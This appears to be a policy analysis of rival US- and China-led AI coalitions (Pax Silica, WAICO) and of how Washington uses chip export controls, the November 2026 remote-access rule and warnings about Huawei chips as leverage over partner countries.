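Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, and it soon had a secretariat in the city. A month later it had 38 members, according to a South China Morning Post count relayed by ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A November editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, gives 37, though the two may simply have counted differently. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, and most are developing countries.

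WAICO is structured more like an international organisation than Pax Silica, which the State Department coordinates itself, but its members' obligations are less clear. Five weeks after the signing, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) still treated as open questions what Kazakhstan had agreed to do through WAICO and whether this would affect any particular Pax Silica project. Without answers, it is hard to judge Washington's claim that the two memberships conflict.

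The main attraction of WAICO is a voice in setting AI standards and rules. Xi Jinping argued at the founding summit that no single country should monopolise AI. A week later, China wrote in a position paper at the United Nations that all countries have the right to choose their own paths of technological development. This message appeals to a government that has just received an American list of unacceptable suppliers. Chinese state media also report that China has committed to provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, though nobody has independently confirmed the number.

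Countries don't need to join WAICO to use free Chinese models. A ministry in Chile can download Qwen as easily as one in Brazil, and a country that left WAICO would lose none of the models already online. Future models could be harder to get, because China has been considering restricting foreign access to some of its most advanced ones, according to Outlook Business. If it did, it could exempt friendly governments, which might make WAICO membership more valuable.

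Some lists of WAICO members include Singapore, but it was probably not a member as of late October 2026, when Business Standard reported that Singapore said it was considering joining. Earlier that month, RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* had described Kazakhstan as the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO. In November, The Standard also gave Kazakhstan as its example of a country in both groups. It described Singapore as seeking AI systems that work with both American and Chinese technology, which does not require membership in either group.

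### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit in Washington, 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (the AI Opportunity Statement). The signatories support regulation that encourages innovation and investment. They plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and to make it easier for private companies to build data centres and AI models across borders. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries, which connects the statement to the American export programme.

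MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That may be a little strong, since the signatories "support" such policies and "aim to champion" them but don't promise to repeal or pass any law. The statement endorses both open and closed models if they are "trusted", but it doesn't define "trusted" or mention Chinese models.

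A country can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica. Estonia did so and became only an observer in the coalition, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Bahrain also signed but is not on the list of members. Middle East AI News reported that Pax Silica had 35 members, but IANS' *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) counted 24 members of the coalition and 35 signatories of the statement.

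### The letter that told countries to choose

On 14 August 2026, four weeks after WAICO's founding, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Officials warned in the draft that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Outlook Business. They wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". They did not name China or WAICO.

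The letter describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment rather than a subscription, but some of the 35 governments it addresses, such as Estonia's and Bahrain's, had never signed the declaration. The declaration also contains no promise to stay out of other groups. Washington would be adding that condition after countries had joined, and threatening to take away their membership if they didn't meet it. Under the test used for the earlier health ministry example, that is coercion. The penalty would be mild if countries lost only their membership, but much more serious if Washington also held back chips.

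There is no public sign that the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when it would be sent. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents", though an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". ChinaTechNews reported that the letter was still unsent on 19 August. Two days later, The Times of Central Asia wrote that the department had not publicly adopted the letter's position.

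By late October, the department had told the press that a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for AI, Business Standard reported. The statement means nearly the same as the letter, but it sets no deadline and names no penalty. The word "substantively" also gives Washington room to tolerate a country that does little more than attend WAICO meetings. The department did not explain how much engagement would disqualify a country.

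China's embassy said that politicising technology and trade would "stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of trying to split the global market in two with a "digital curtain". Beijing has an interest in this argument because it needs to recruit countries that already have ties to the United States. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly says in Business Standard that China has to court third countries to build its coalition, whereas Washington starts with a network of allies and can be choosier.

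### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June 2026. The State Department publicised the signing because Kazakhstan was the first Central Asian member and has large mineral reserves. Three weeks later Madiyev was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the conference the next day, opened his speech in Mandarin, and spoke before the UN secretary-general, according to RUSI. Tokayev has also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana.

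This looks deliberate. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China, and its official foreign policy is to keep useful relations with competing powers. It also has an economic reason to want AI from anyone who will supply it. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes that AI can make the rest of the economy more productive and become an export industry. In the year before Tokayev's speech, the government set up an AI ministry, brought an AI law into force and adopted a digital strategy through 2029 that it can't carry out with Kazakhstan's own technology.

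Kazakhstan depends on the United States for chips, the part of its AI systems that is hardest to replace. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s. Its two best-known Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on Meta's open-weight models, and Google has agreed to run a cloud site in Astana.

The largest project is a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town with big power stations. In June the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements for it with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. They plan to invest $10 billion and install 100,000 chips. Madiyev wants the first 186 megawatts to start operating in 2027. That would be enough for roughly 56,000 to 81,000 chips if each used as much power as Humain's orders in Saudi Arabia imply.

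Chinese investment in Kazakhstan reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials cited by Business Standard, and Xi and Tokayev met in July to expand their countries' work under the Belt and Road programme. China also supplies parts of several layers of Kazakhstan's AI stack, according to RUSI. The investment figure covers the whole economy, so it isn't comparable with the plans for Ekibastuz, but it shows what Kazakhstan might risk if it gave up WAICO under American pressure and Beijing took offence.

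Kazakhstan also has minerals that Washington wants. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, The Times of Central Asia reports. American technology companies want more electricity for AI, and nuclear power stations are one source of it. Kazakhstan also processes beryllium, tantalum and niobium, and Eurasian Resources Group, a mining company, plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year there. Gallium is used in some kinds of chips, and China dominates its processing. The coalition is already short of mineral suppliers, so expelling Kazakhstan would weaken it.

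Kazakhstan has not visibly been punished so far. Reuters reported the draft letter in August, and on 2 October Kazakhtelecom, a related company and Firebird signed a further agreement for a data centre. Later that month, RUSI found that the Ekibastuz site was under construction. In November, The Standard still counted Kazakhstan in both groups. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration that month, but neither did 15 other Pax Silica signatories, so this is weak evidence of punishment.

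The chips for Ekibastuz will be a better test. Washington could delay their export licences without linking the delay to WAICO, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was political or bureaucratic. An American licence had already delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer by December 2024, 19 months before WAICO existed. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now affiliated with Harvard, told Business Standard that the country was in a "very precarious spot". She also said that "everyone is hedging". That is a fair description of the region, but RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* found in September that no other country had formally joined both coalitions.

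### Indonesia joins one and works with both

Indonesia hedges differently, having joined WAICO without signing Pax Silica, so the State Department has no Pax Silica membership to revoke. Its main promises to Washington are in the February trade agreement, which does not forbid it from joining a Chinese-led organisation. Malaysia, another WAICO member outside Pax Silica, is in a similar position.

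Like Kazakhstan, Indonesia has minerals that both sides want, especially nickel and copper. Mari Pangestu of its National Economic Council says Indonesia should be able to "choose the best system". That will be easier for models than for chips. Indonesia can compare DeepSeek with an American model in an afternoon, but it needs an American licence for advanced chips, which WAICO cannot issue.

### The Philippine zone and the question of American law

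The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and has no obvious wish to balance between the two coalitions, but it has argued with Washington over what membership means inside its borders.

The coalition's most ambitious project is a proposed 1,620-hectare industrial hub in New Clark City, north of Manila. Companies there would make and ship goods for AI and other technologies. The Daily Tribune reports projections of up to 180 billion pesos in annual revenue and nearly 200,000 jobs. About 30 companies had expressed non-binding interest by July.

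Helberg visited the site on 18 May. The same day, Joshua Bingcang, president of the Philippine agency that develops former military bases, said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity, which would normally protect them from prosecution in Philippine courts. He said that his government had refused both requests and that the project would remain under Philippine jurisdiction.

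A week later Helberg denied that the United States had sought diplomatic immunity. He wrote that his earlier remarks had been taken out of context and that it only wanted legal certainty and predictability for investors. A State Department spokesperson then declined to address the difference between his account and the Philippine officials' account.

The two versions conflict on immunity but could be compatible on American law. An American official could see American law as the simplest way to reassure an investor who doesn't trust local courts, while a Philippine official would see it as a request to give up sovereignty over part of the country. One less drastic option is a contract that sends commercial disputes to international arbitration and leaves criminal law to the host country. Without a published American proposal, it is impossible to say how far the original request went.

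On 1 December Helberg told reporters that the Philippines would decide what to build and that both governments were working towards an arrangement that treats Philippine law as "sacrosanct". He named no tenants, special rules or date for an agreement. More than seven months after the Philippines joined, the terms that companies would need before investing were still unsettled.

Opposition to the zone began before the argument about immunity. In April, the farmers' organisation Kilusang Magbubukid ng Pilipinas called it a "massive sellout" and warned that it would displace farming and fishing communities. Other farmers' and fishers' groups also objected. A coalition of scientists and technologists feared that the Philippines would export its nickel, copper and cobalt while the more valuable work stayed abroad. Left-wing members of Congress raised constitutional objections in May. Philippine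 trade officials replied that foreign companies would have to cover the social costs of their projects without government subsidies.

Protests grew in November before a summit of Southeast Asian leaders. Police used force against demonstrators and made mass arrests. Kapatid, a group that campaigns for political prisoners, said their number had risen from 551 to 857 in a single day. The unrest gives President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. a reason to resist special legal terms for Americans, however much he wants the investment.

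### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, Helberg gathered some of the Pax Silica members for a "Founders Retreat", where ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. This group comprised all seven founders of Pax Silica and three countries that joined in early 2026. The Philippines did not sign, although it would host the coalition's most ambitious project.

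The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mainly defines two things the signatories want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage. The term also covers technologies whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security. "Critical infrastructure" covers the physical and digital systems those supply chains depend on, including ports, energy, communications, logistics networks and the digital platforms that manage them.

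These definitions are broad enough to cover a lot of Chinese equipment. Suppose a port in Singapore ships AI servers and manages its containers with Chinese software. The software could count as critical infrastructure if hostile control of it, or a leak of the data passing through it, would cause significant harm. But the signatories did not agree on who counts as hostile. Singapore could decide the software is safe and keep it, or wait ten years to replace it, without breaking the declaration.

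The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on the following subjects:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

The fourth group might deal with sites such as New Clark City, though the department hasn't said so. At the time of signing, none of the five groups had an announced budget, timetable or power to bind governments.

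The declaration requires no export controls, creates no penalties, and does not ban Chinese suppliers or membership in WAICO. VOA reported that the ten countries would work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies, but the text supports this only in general terms. The signatories call protection a "shared endeavor" and reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each country keeps its own rules. They also did not agree on a single name for the technology, and a footnote explains that for some participants, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

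The shared definitions may still be useful to Washington. Officials who want a partner to restrict a Chinese port operator can now point to a text in which that partner agreed that ports matter to AI security. The trade agreement with Indonesia already includes an obligation that addresses a similar concern about port software. The United States seems to seek agreement on the principle first and negotiate the duties later, country by country or in the working groups.

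Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the next week, according to Anews. There is no clear evidence that they did. The Daily Tribune's report on his briefing of 1 December, more than two weeks after the ceremony, still mentioned only the United States and nine partners.

China's public response was restrained. The day after the signing was announced, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, VOA reported. She announced no countermeasures and said the two governments were still in contact about a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that week.

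Some Pax Silica signatories also attended the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. After Trump left, the prime ministers of Australia and Singapore met Chinese leaders, according to The Standard. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's Lawrence Wong highlighted practical cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing. Neither country had to leave Pax Silica to do this. If Singapore also joins WAICO, the State Department will have to decide whether its rule against belonging to both coalitions applies to a founder of Pax Silica.

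## How does Washington use access to chips, computing power and models as leverage?

Expulsion from Pax Silica would do a country little harm by itself, but losing access to American-designed AI chips would do far more, because no other supplier could supply enough replacements. Washington controls that access through export licences. Since November 2026 it has also claimed the right to decide which foreign data centres may rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It has restricted some American AI models too, and President Trump has threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad.

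### Why American rules apply in foreign data centres

Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to David Feith in an analysis for the Hudson Institute. The gap in production is wider. Feith cites an IFP estimate that American output in 2026 will equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output that year will be less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian technology news report. A government that Washington turns down could not order a few hundred thousand comparable chips from Huawei instead, even if Beijing wanted to help.

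Most of Nvidia's chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so Washington needs a legal basis for controlling products that may never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to foreign-made items if their makers relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an advanced AI chip stays under that law after a foreign company builds it into a server. The server's owner may then need American permission to resell it.

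BIS, the export-control office, enforces its rules abroad. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay the agency $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and car software that came from outside the United States, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

### The diffusion rule and its three tiers

The Biden administration tried to set terms for the whole world at once. In January 2025, days before President Trump took office, it published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

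- Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips with few limits.
- Most other countries had a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips for 2025 to 2027. Governments could raise it by signing security agreements with Washington, and companies could apply for larger allowances if they met security standards.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off.

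Small orders were exempt. A customer in the middle tier could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence.

The rule also limited where the big cloud companies could build. An approved operator could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one non-allied country, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. An American operator had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. If Microsoft had owned a million identical chips, it could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 in the middle tier as a whole.

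On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS said the requirements would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The complaint about relations had some force, since Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, were in the middle tier.

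But the tiers made planning easier for a country like Malaysia, because its government could look up its cap in the rule and see what it would have to do to get more. After May 2025 it no longer had a set figure to plan around.

### Bargaining case by case

BIS promised a replacement and took 18 months to issue one. In the meantime, Washington's leverage over a country depended on whether older rules required licences there. The Gulf states still needed licences, so American officials could grant them in exchange for the investment and security promises described earlier. Washington had little of this leverage over Singapore. Companies there needed no licence and could buy advanced chips freely for their data centres for more than two years, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

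Washington also bargained over chip sales to China itself. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data that a House committee released in November.

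ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned all the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Washington therefore let Chinese companies have some of these chips in China, where it has little chance of inspecting them, but did not rule on requests for the same chips in friendlier countries. Deciding case by case can give Washington flexibility, but it makes the policy hard for outsiders to work out.

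### Renting chips that China cannot buy

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for use outside China. BIS restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them by the hour to a Chinese laboratory, whose engineers would log in from Beijing, train a model and download it.

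American officials had long treated renting out computing power as a service that export law did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security once advised that a cloud company selling computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would change the law, but the Senate has not passed it (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

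An investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, helped push the Trump administration to act against China's indirect access to American chips. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and has rented computing power to Chinese companies. Investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 but still had not blacklisted it by early November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. President Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

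BIS released its rule on rentals on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, and blacklisted Megaspeed the following week. The announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS, which must now enforce the rule, seems to have been reluctant to issue it.

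### What the November rule requires of data centres

The central provision covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. Anyone who supplies one with advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". (The rule treats companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries the same way, and looks through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent.)

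Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed as the trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a data centre crosses the threshold with 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. That is very little computing power by the standards of AI training. The diffusion rule would have let one customer import more than twice as much in a year without a licence.

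Suppose a Malaysian company runs 5,000 B200s in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and rents 300 of them to a Chinese laboratory, which keeps it below the threshold. If it rents out another 40, it needs a licence even though no chip has moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia. The extra 40 would still count towards the threshold in a second building if the two sites share work over a network. The company's supplier would also need a licence for its next delivery to that data centre, even if the new chips were for a Malaysian bank.

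The rule also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean start-up rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that counts as Chinese use.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects a chip seller to get the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns each customer, and to be able to hand them over. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that compliance could be as simple as collecting basic customer information. That may be true for a cloud company with a few large tenants, but tracing ownership would be much more work for one with thousands of customers, some of them resellers.

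Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", so an operator that ignores the deadline might keep its existing chips but get no more. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government formally published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Korea Times had reported that it took effect immediately, three days earlier. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

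One notable exemption covers "commercial recommender systems". A Chinese video app can rent any number of chips to choose which clip to show next, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS, but it cannot use them to generate clips. An outside observer cannot tell from the chips which of the two they are being used for. The analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The exemption could matter a great deal to DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk believes is probably ByteDance.

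A Chinese company can still rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States have not been exported. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May that controlling only rentals from data centres abroad would encourage Chinese companies to try renting from American ones. ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this.

### Is the rule lawful?

BIS had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Fedasiuk says that the Commerce Department considered regulating computing services as early as the mid-2000s, but that its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. The Senate has not given it that authority since. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether current law supports every part of the rule.

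BIS also argues that some past rentals were already illegal. It reads its 2023 rule as requiring a licence whenever a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier projects "contestable", and they fit poorly with BIS's earlier advice. The claims still add to Washington's leverage, because a data centre owner in Johor with one big Chinese tenant now has to worry about penalties for the past three years as well as future licences, and may prefer cooperating to disputing them.

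### Five countries that need extra licences

The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will judge each application partly by how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. If Malaysia's government inspects more warehouses and shares more data, for example, Malaysian companies should find chips easier to get. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may penalise them with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

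Joining Pax Silica, the American coalition, has not exempted members from US export controls. Singapore helped to found it and signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS released the rule, but applications for Singapore still get case-by-case review. Applications for Kazakhstan, which also belongs to the Chinese-led WAICO, start with a presumption of approval because it is in an older group of countries with that review policy (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The US has also limited who can design advanced chips for manufacture abroad, to stop Chinese companies from ordering them at foreign factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says these limits will immediately disrupt designers in Israel, another founder, unless BIS has already approved them.

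Buyers with American headquarters or parents don't need the five-country licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Amazon can therefore bring chips into São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian cloud company has to wait for. The exemption makes sense for security, since Washington can punish Amazon more easily than a Brazilian company. It also gives American companies an advantage over local ones, and governments that want their own AI industries are likely to notice. American operators still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

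### How much computing power does China rent?

Remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to an IFP estimate reported by Nikkei Asia and cited in Business Standard. IFP counted chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, all converted into H100 equivalents. ServerNews reports that for 2026 IFP estimated about 1 million of 4.6 million H100 equivalents would be rented, which is closer to 22 per cent than 25. For 2027 it forecasts 2.8 million out of 8.8 million.

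ChinaTalk's model puts the share at about a fifth for November 2026. In April its estimate was more than a third. Such a large revision within seven months suggests that these numbers are very uncertain. Nobody outside the cloud companies can see their customer lists, so analysts infer who the tenants are. ChinaTalk relied partly on Epoch AI's tracking of individual data centres. About 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, so a wrong guess about one tenant would change the total a lot.

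The kind of computing power China rents matters more than its share of the total. Many of the chips China makes end up in small clusters, while rented chips tend to sit in clusters large enough to train a leading model. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents a third of its computing power suitable for such training, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

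ChinaTalk calculates that each 10% of this rented computing power that the rule actually cuts off would set back China's computing supply for leading models by just over a month by the end of 2028. The result depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants and how many intermediaries get around the rule, and both are guesses for now.

### Reactions in Southeast Asia and Brazil

Singapore and Malaysia were already trying to show that they took smuggling seriously. In the week before the rule, Singapore confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia. Malaysia said it was checking whether chips had been re-exported, and its trade ministry said it "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls". The trade minister also said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according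 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors could compare the two figures and question, for example, a data centre that reports 10,000 chips but draws only enough power for 3,000.

All of this concerned hardware that might have been sent on illegally. Renting out chips that stay in Johor is a much larger business for Malaysia, and its government has welcomed it. If BIS refuses licences for the biggest Chinese tenants, their landlords could be left with half-empty buildings. If it grants them, Malaysia keeps the business but depends on American officials to renew the licences. The rule applies to Malaysian data centres even though Malaysia's trade agreement with Washington, which includes a promise to follow American export controls, is not in force.

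Companies began to adjust before the rule came out. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle dropped a deal in early November, after American officials raised concerns, that would reportedly have let Tencent use 100,000 chips for five years. Outside Johor, Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam accounts for most of the overseas capacity linked to Chinese tenants. Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to the White House.

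Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. Fedasiuk called it "the outlier" and said he did not follow it closely. He suggested that Brazil was a growing hub for computing power with looser rules on disclosing who operates companies, though that could describe many countries. Brasília may suspect a political motive because Brazil belongs to WAICO, but BIS left dozens of other WAICO members off the list. Governments and companies can ask BIS for changes until the comment period ends in mid-January 2027, though the rule applies in the meantime.

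### Restrictions on American models

In June 2026 Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Such controls can work much faster than controls on chips, because a data centre abroad keeps the processors it has already bought, while foreign customers lose a closed model as soon as the provider closes their accounts. A hospital that had built its records system around such a model would have to find another model.

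Partner governments had heard for a year that American AI was the dependable choice. The episode showed them that Washington could withhold the best of it from friendly countries, a fear that had been mostly theoretical. The criticism from Saif Khan and Brookings, described earlier, dates from this period. But the diplomatic damage seems to have been limited. In August the State Department was still drafting its letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, so apparently none had withdrawn over the controls. Signing a statement demands little of a government, however, and a signatory could stay on the list while quietly choosing a model that nobody can switch off.

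The diffusion rule included a general control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS formally abolished it in November, five months after the restrictions on Anthropic. Nothing in the new rule indicates whether a foreign ministry planning to build on an American model can count on access to the next version.

### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after the rentals rule took effect, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. He has not yet acted on the threat. A president normally needs Congress to create a tax, and the Supreme Court had ruled in February that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose his reciprocal tariffs. A tariff would be poorly suited to this purpose anyway, because a data centre in Malaysia imports nothing into the United States.

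The threat conflicts with much of the policy described so far. A tax would fall on the companies that Washington has been encouraging to go abroad through the export programme and the November rule's exemption for American buyers.

In the earlier example, a cheap government loan cut the cost of the American bid to the health ministry from $100 million to $75 million, compared with $70 million for the Chinese bid. If Congress passed a 10 per cent tax on the project and the consortium added it to the price, the ministry would lose $10 million of that $25 million saving, and the American bid would cost $85 million.

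The two policies are consistent only if the aim is to keep the largest training clusters at home and sell smaller systems abroad. The diffusion rule took a similar approach by requiring American operators to keep half of their computing power in the United States, but the Trump administration scrapped it as a burden on business. An American company could also avoid a tax on ownership by selling its chips to a local operator, which would leave Washington with less control over who rents them.

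## How does Washington discourage the use of Chinese chips and models?

Washington relies mainly on warnings. It has told companies around the world that using Huawei's AI chips may break American law, instructed diplomats to argue that several Chinese models were copied from American ones, and published tests in which Chinese models usually perform worse. It has imposed far fewer penalties. By mid-November 2026, the United States had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over their models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published by Hindustan Times.

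### A legal warning about Huawei's chips

On 13 May 2025, the day the Trump administration announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS also warned industry about Chinese AI chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but applies to every Chinese chip above a certain level of performance. The legal argument has four steps:

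1. Chinese companies probably design these chips with American software, or make them on equipment that depends on American technology. The foreign direct product rule then puts the chips under American export law.
2. The designer therefore needed an American licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send the finished chips back.
3. If nobody obtained those licences, the companies probably broke American law when they made the chips.
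4. General Prohibition 10, a clause in the export regulations, forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, store or service an item if they know that it is connected with a violation.

Under the regulations, "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, and BIS had just told the whole industry that the probability was high. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) compares this with a list BIS published after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which named aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of the controls. A company that serviced a listed plane could no longer claim ignorance.

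Suppose the health ministry from the earlier example chooses the Chinese data centre, and it runs on Ascend chips. American prosecutors are unlikely to pursue the health minister, but the ministry still needs a bank to finance the servers and companies to maintain the software. Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce, reports that BIS officials told industry groups that a software update could count as servicing the chip. They took a similar view of selling a part to someone who would build it into an Ascend server. An American software company might turn the ministry away, since the penalties include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this broad reading unclear, because supplying a part for a server is arguably not using or servicing the chip inside it.

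BIS first said publicly that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. Within days it had softened this to a warning about the "risks" of using Chinese AI chips, The Japan Times reported. China's commerce ministry said that the substance had not changed, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry was largely right, because BIS still warns companies "in the United States and abroad" in its guidance that they could face criminal penalties. The new wording mainly allows for buyers whose suppliers had the licences, and there are probably few of those.

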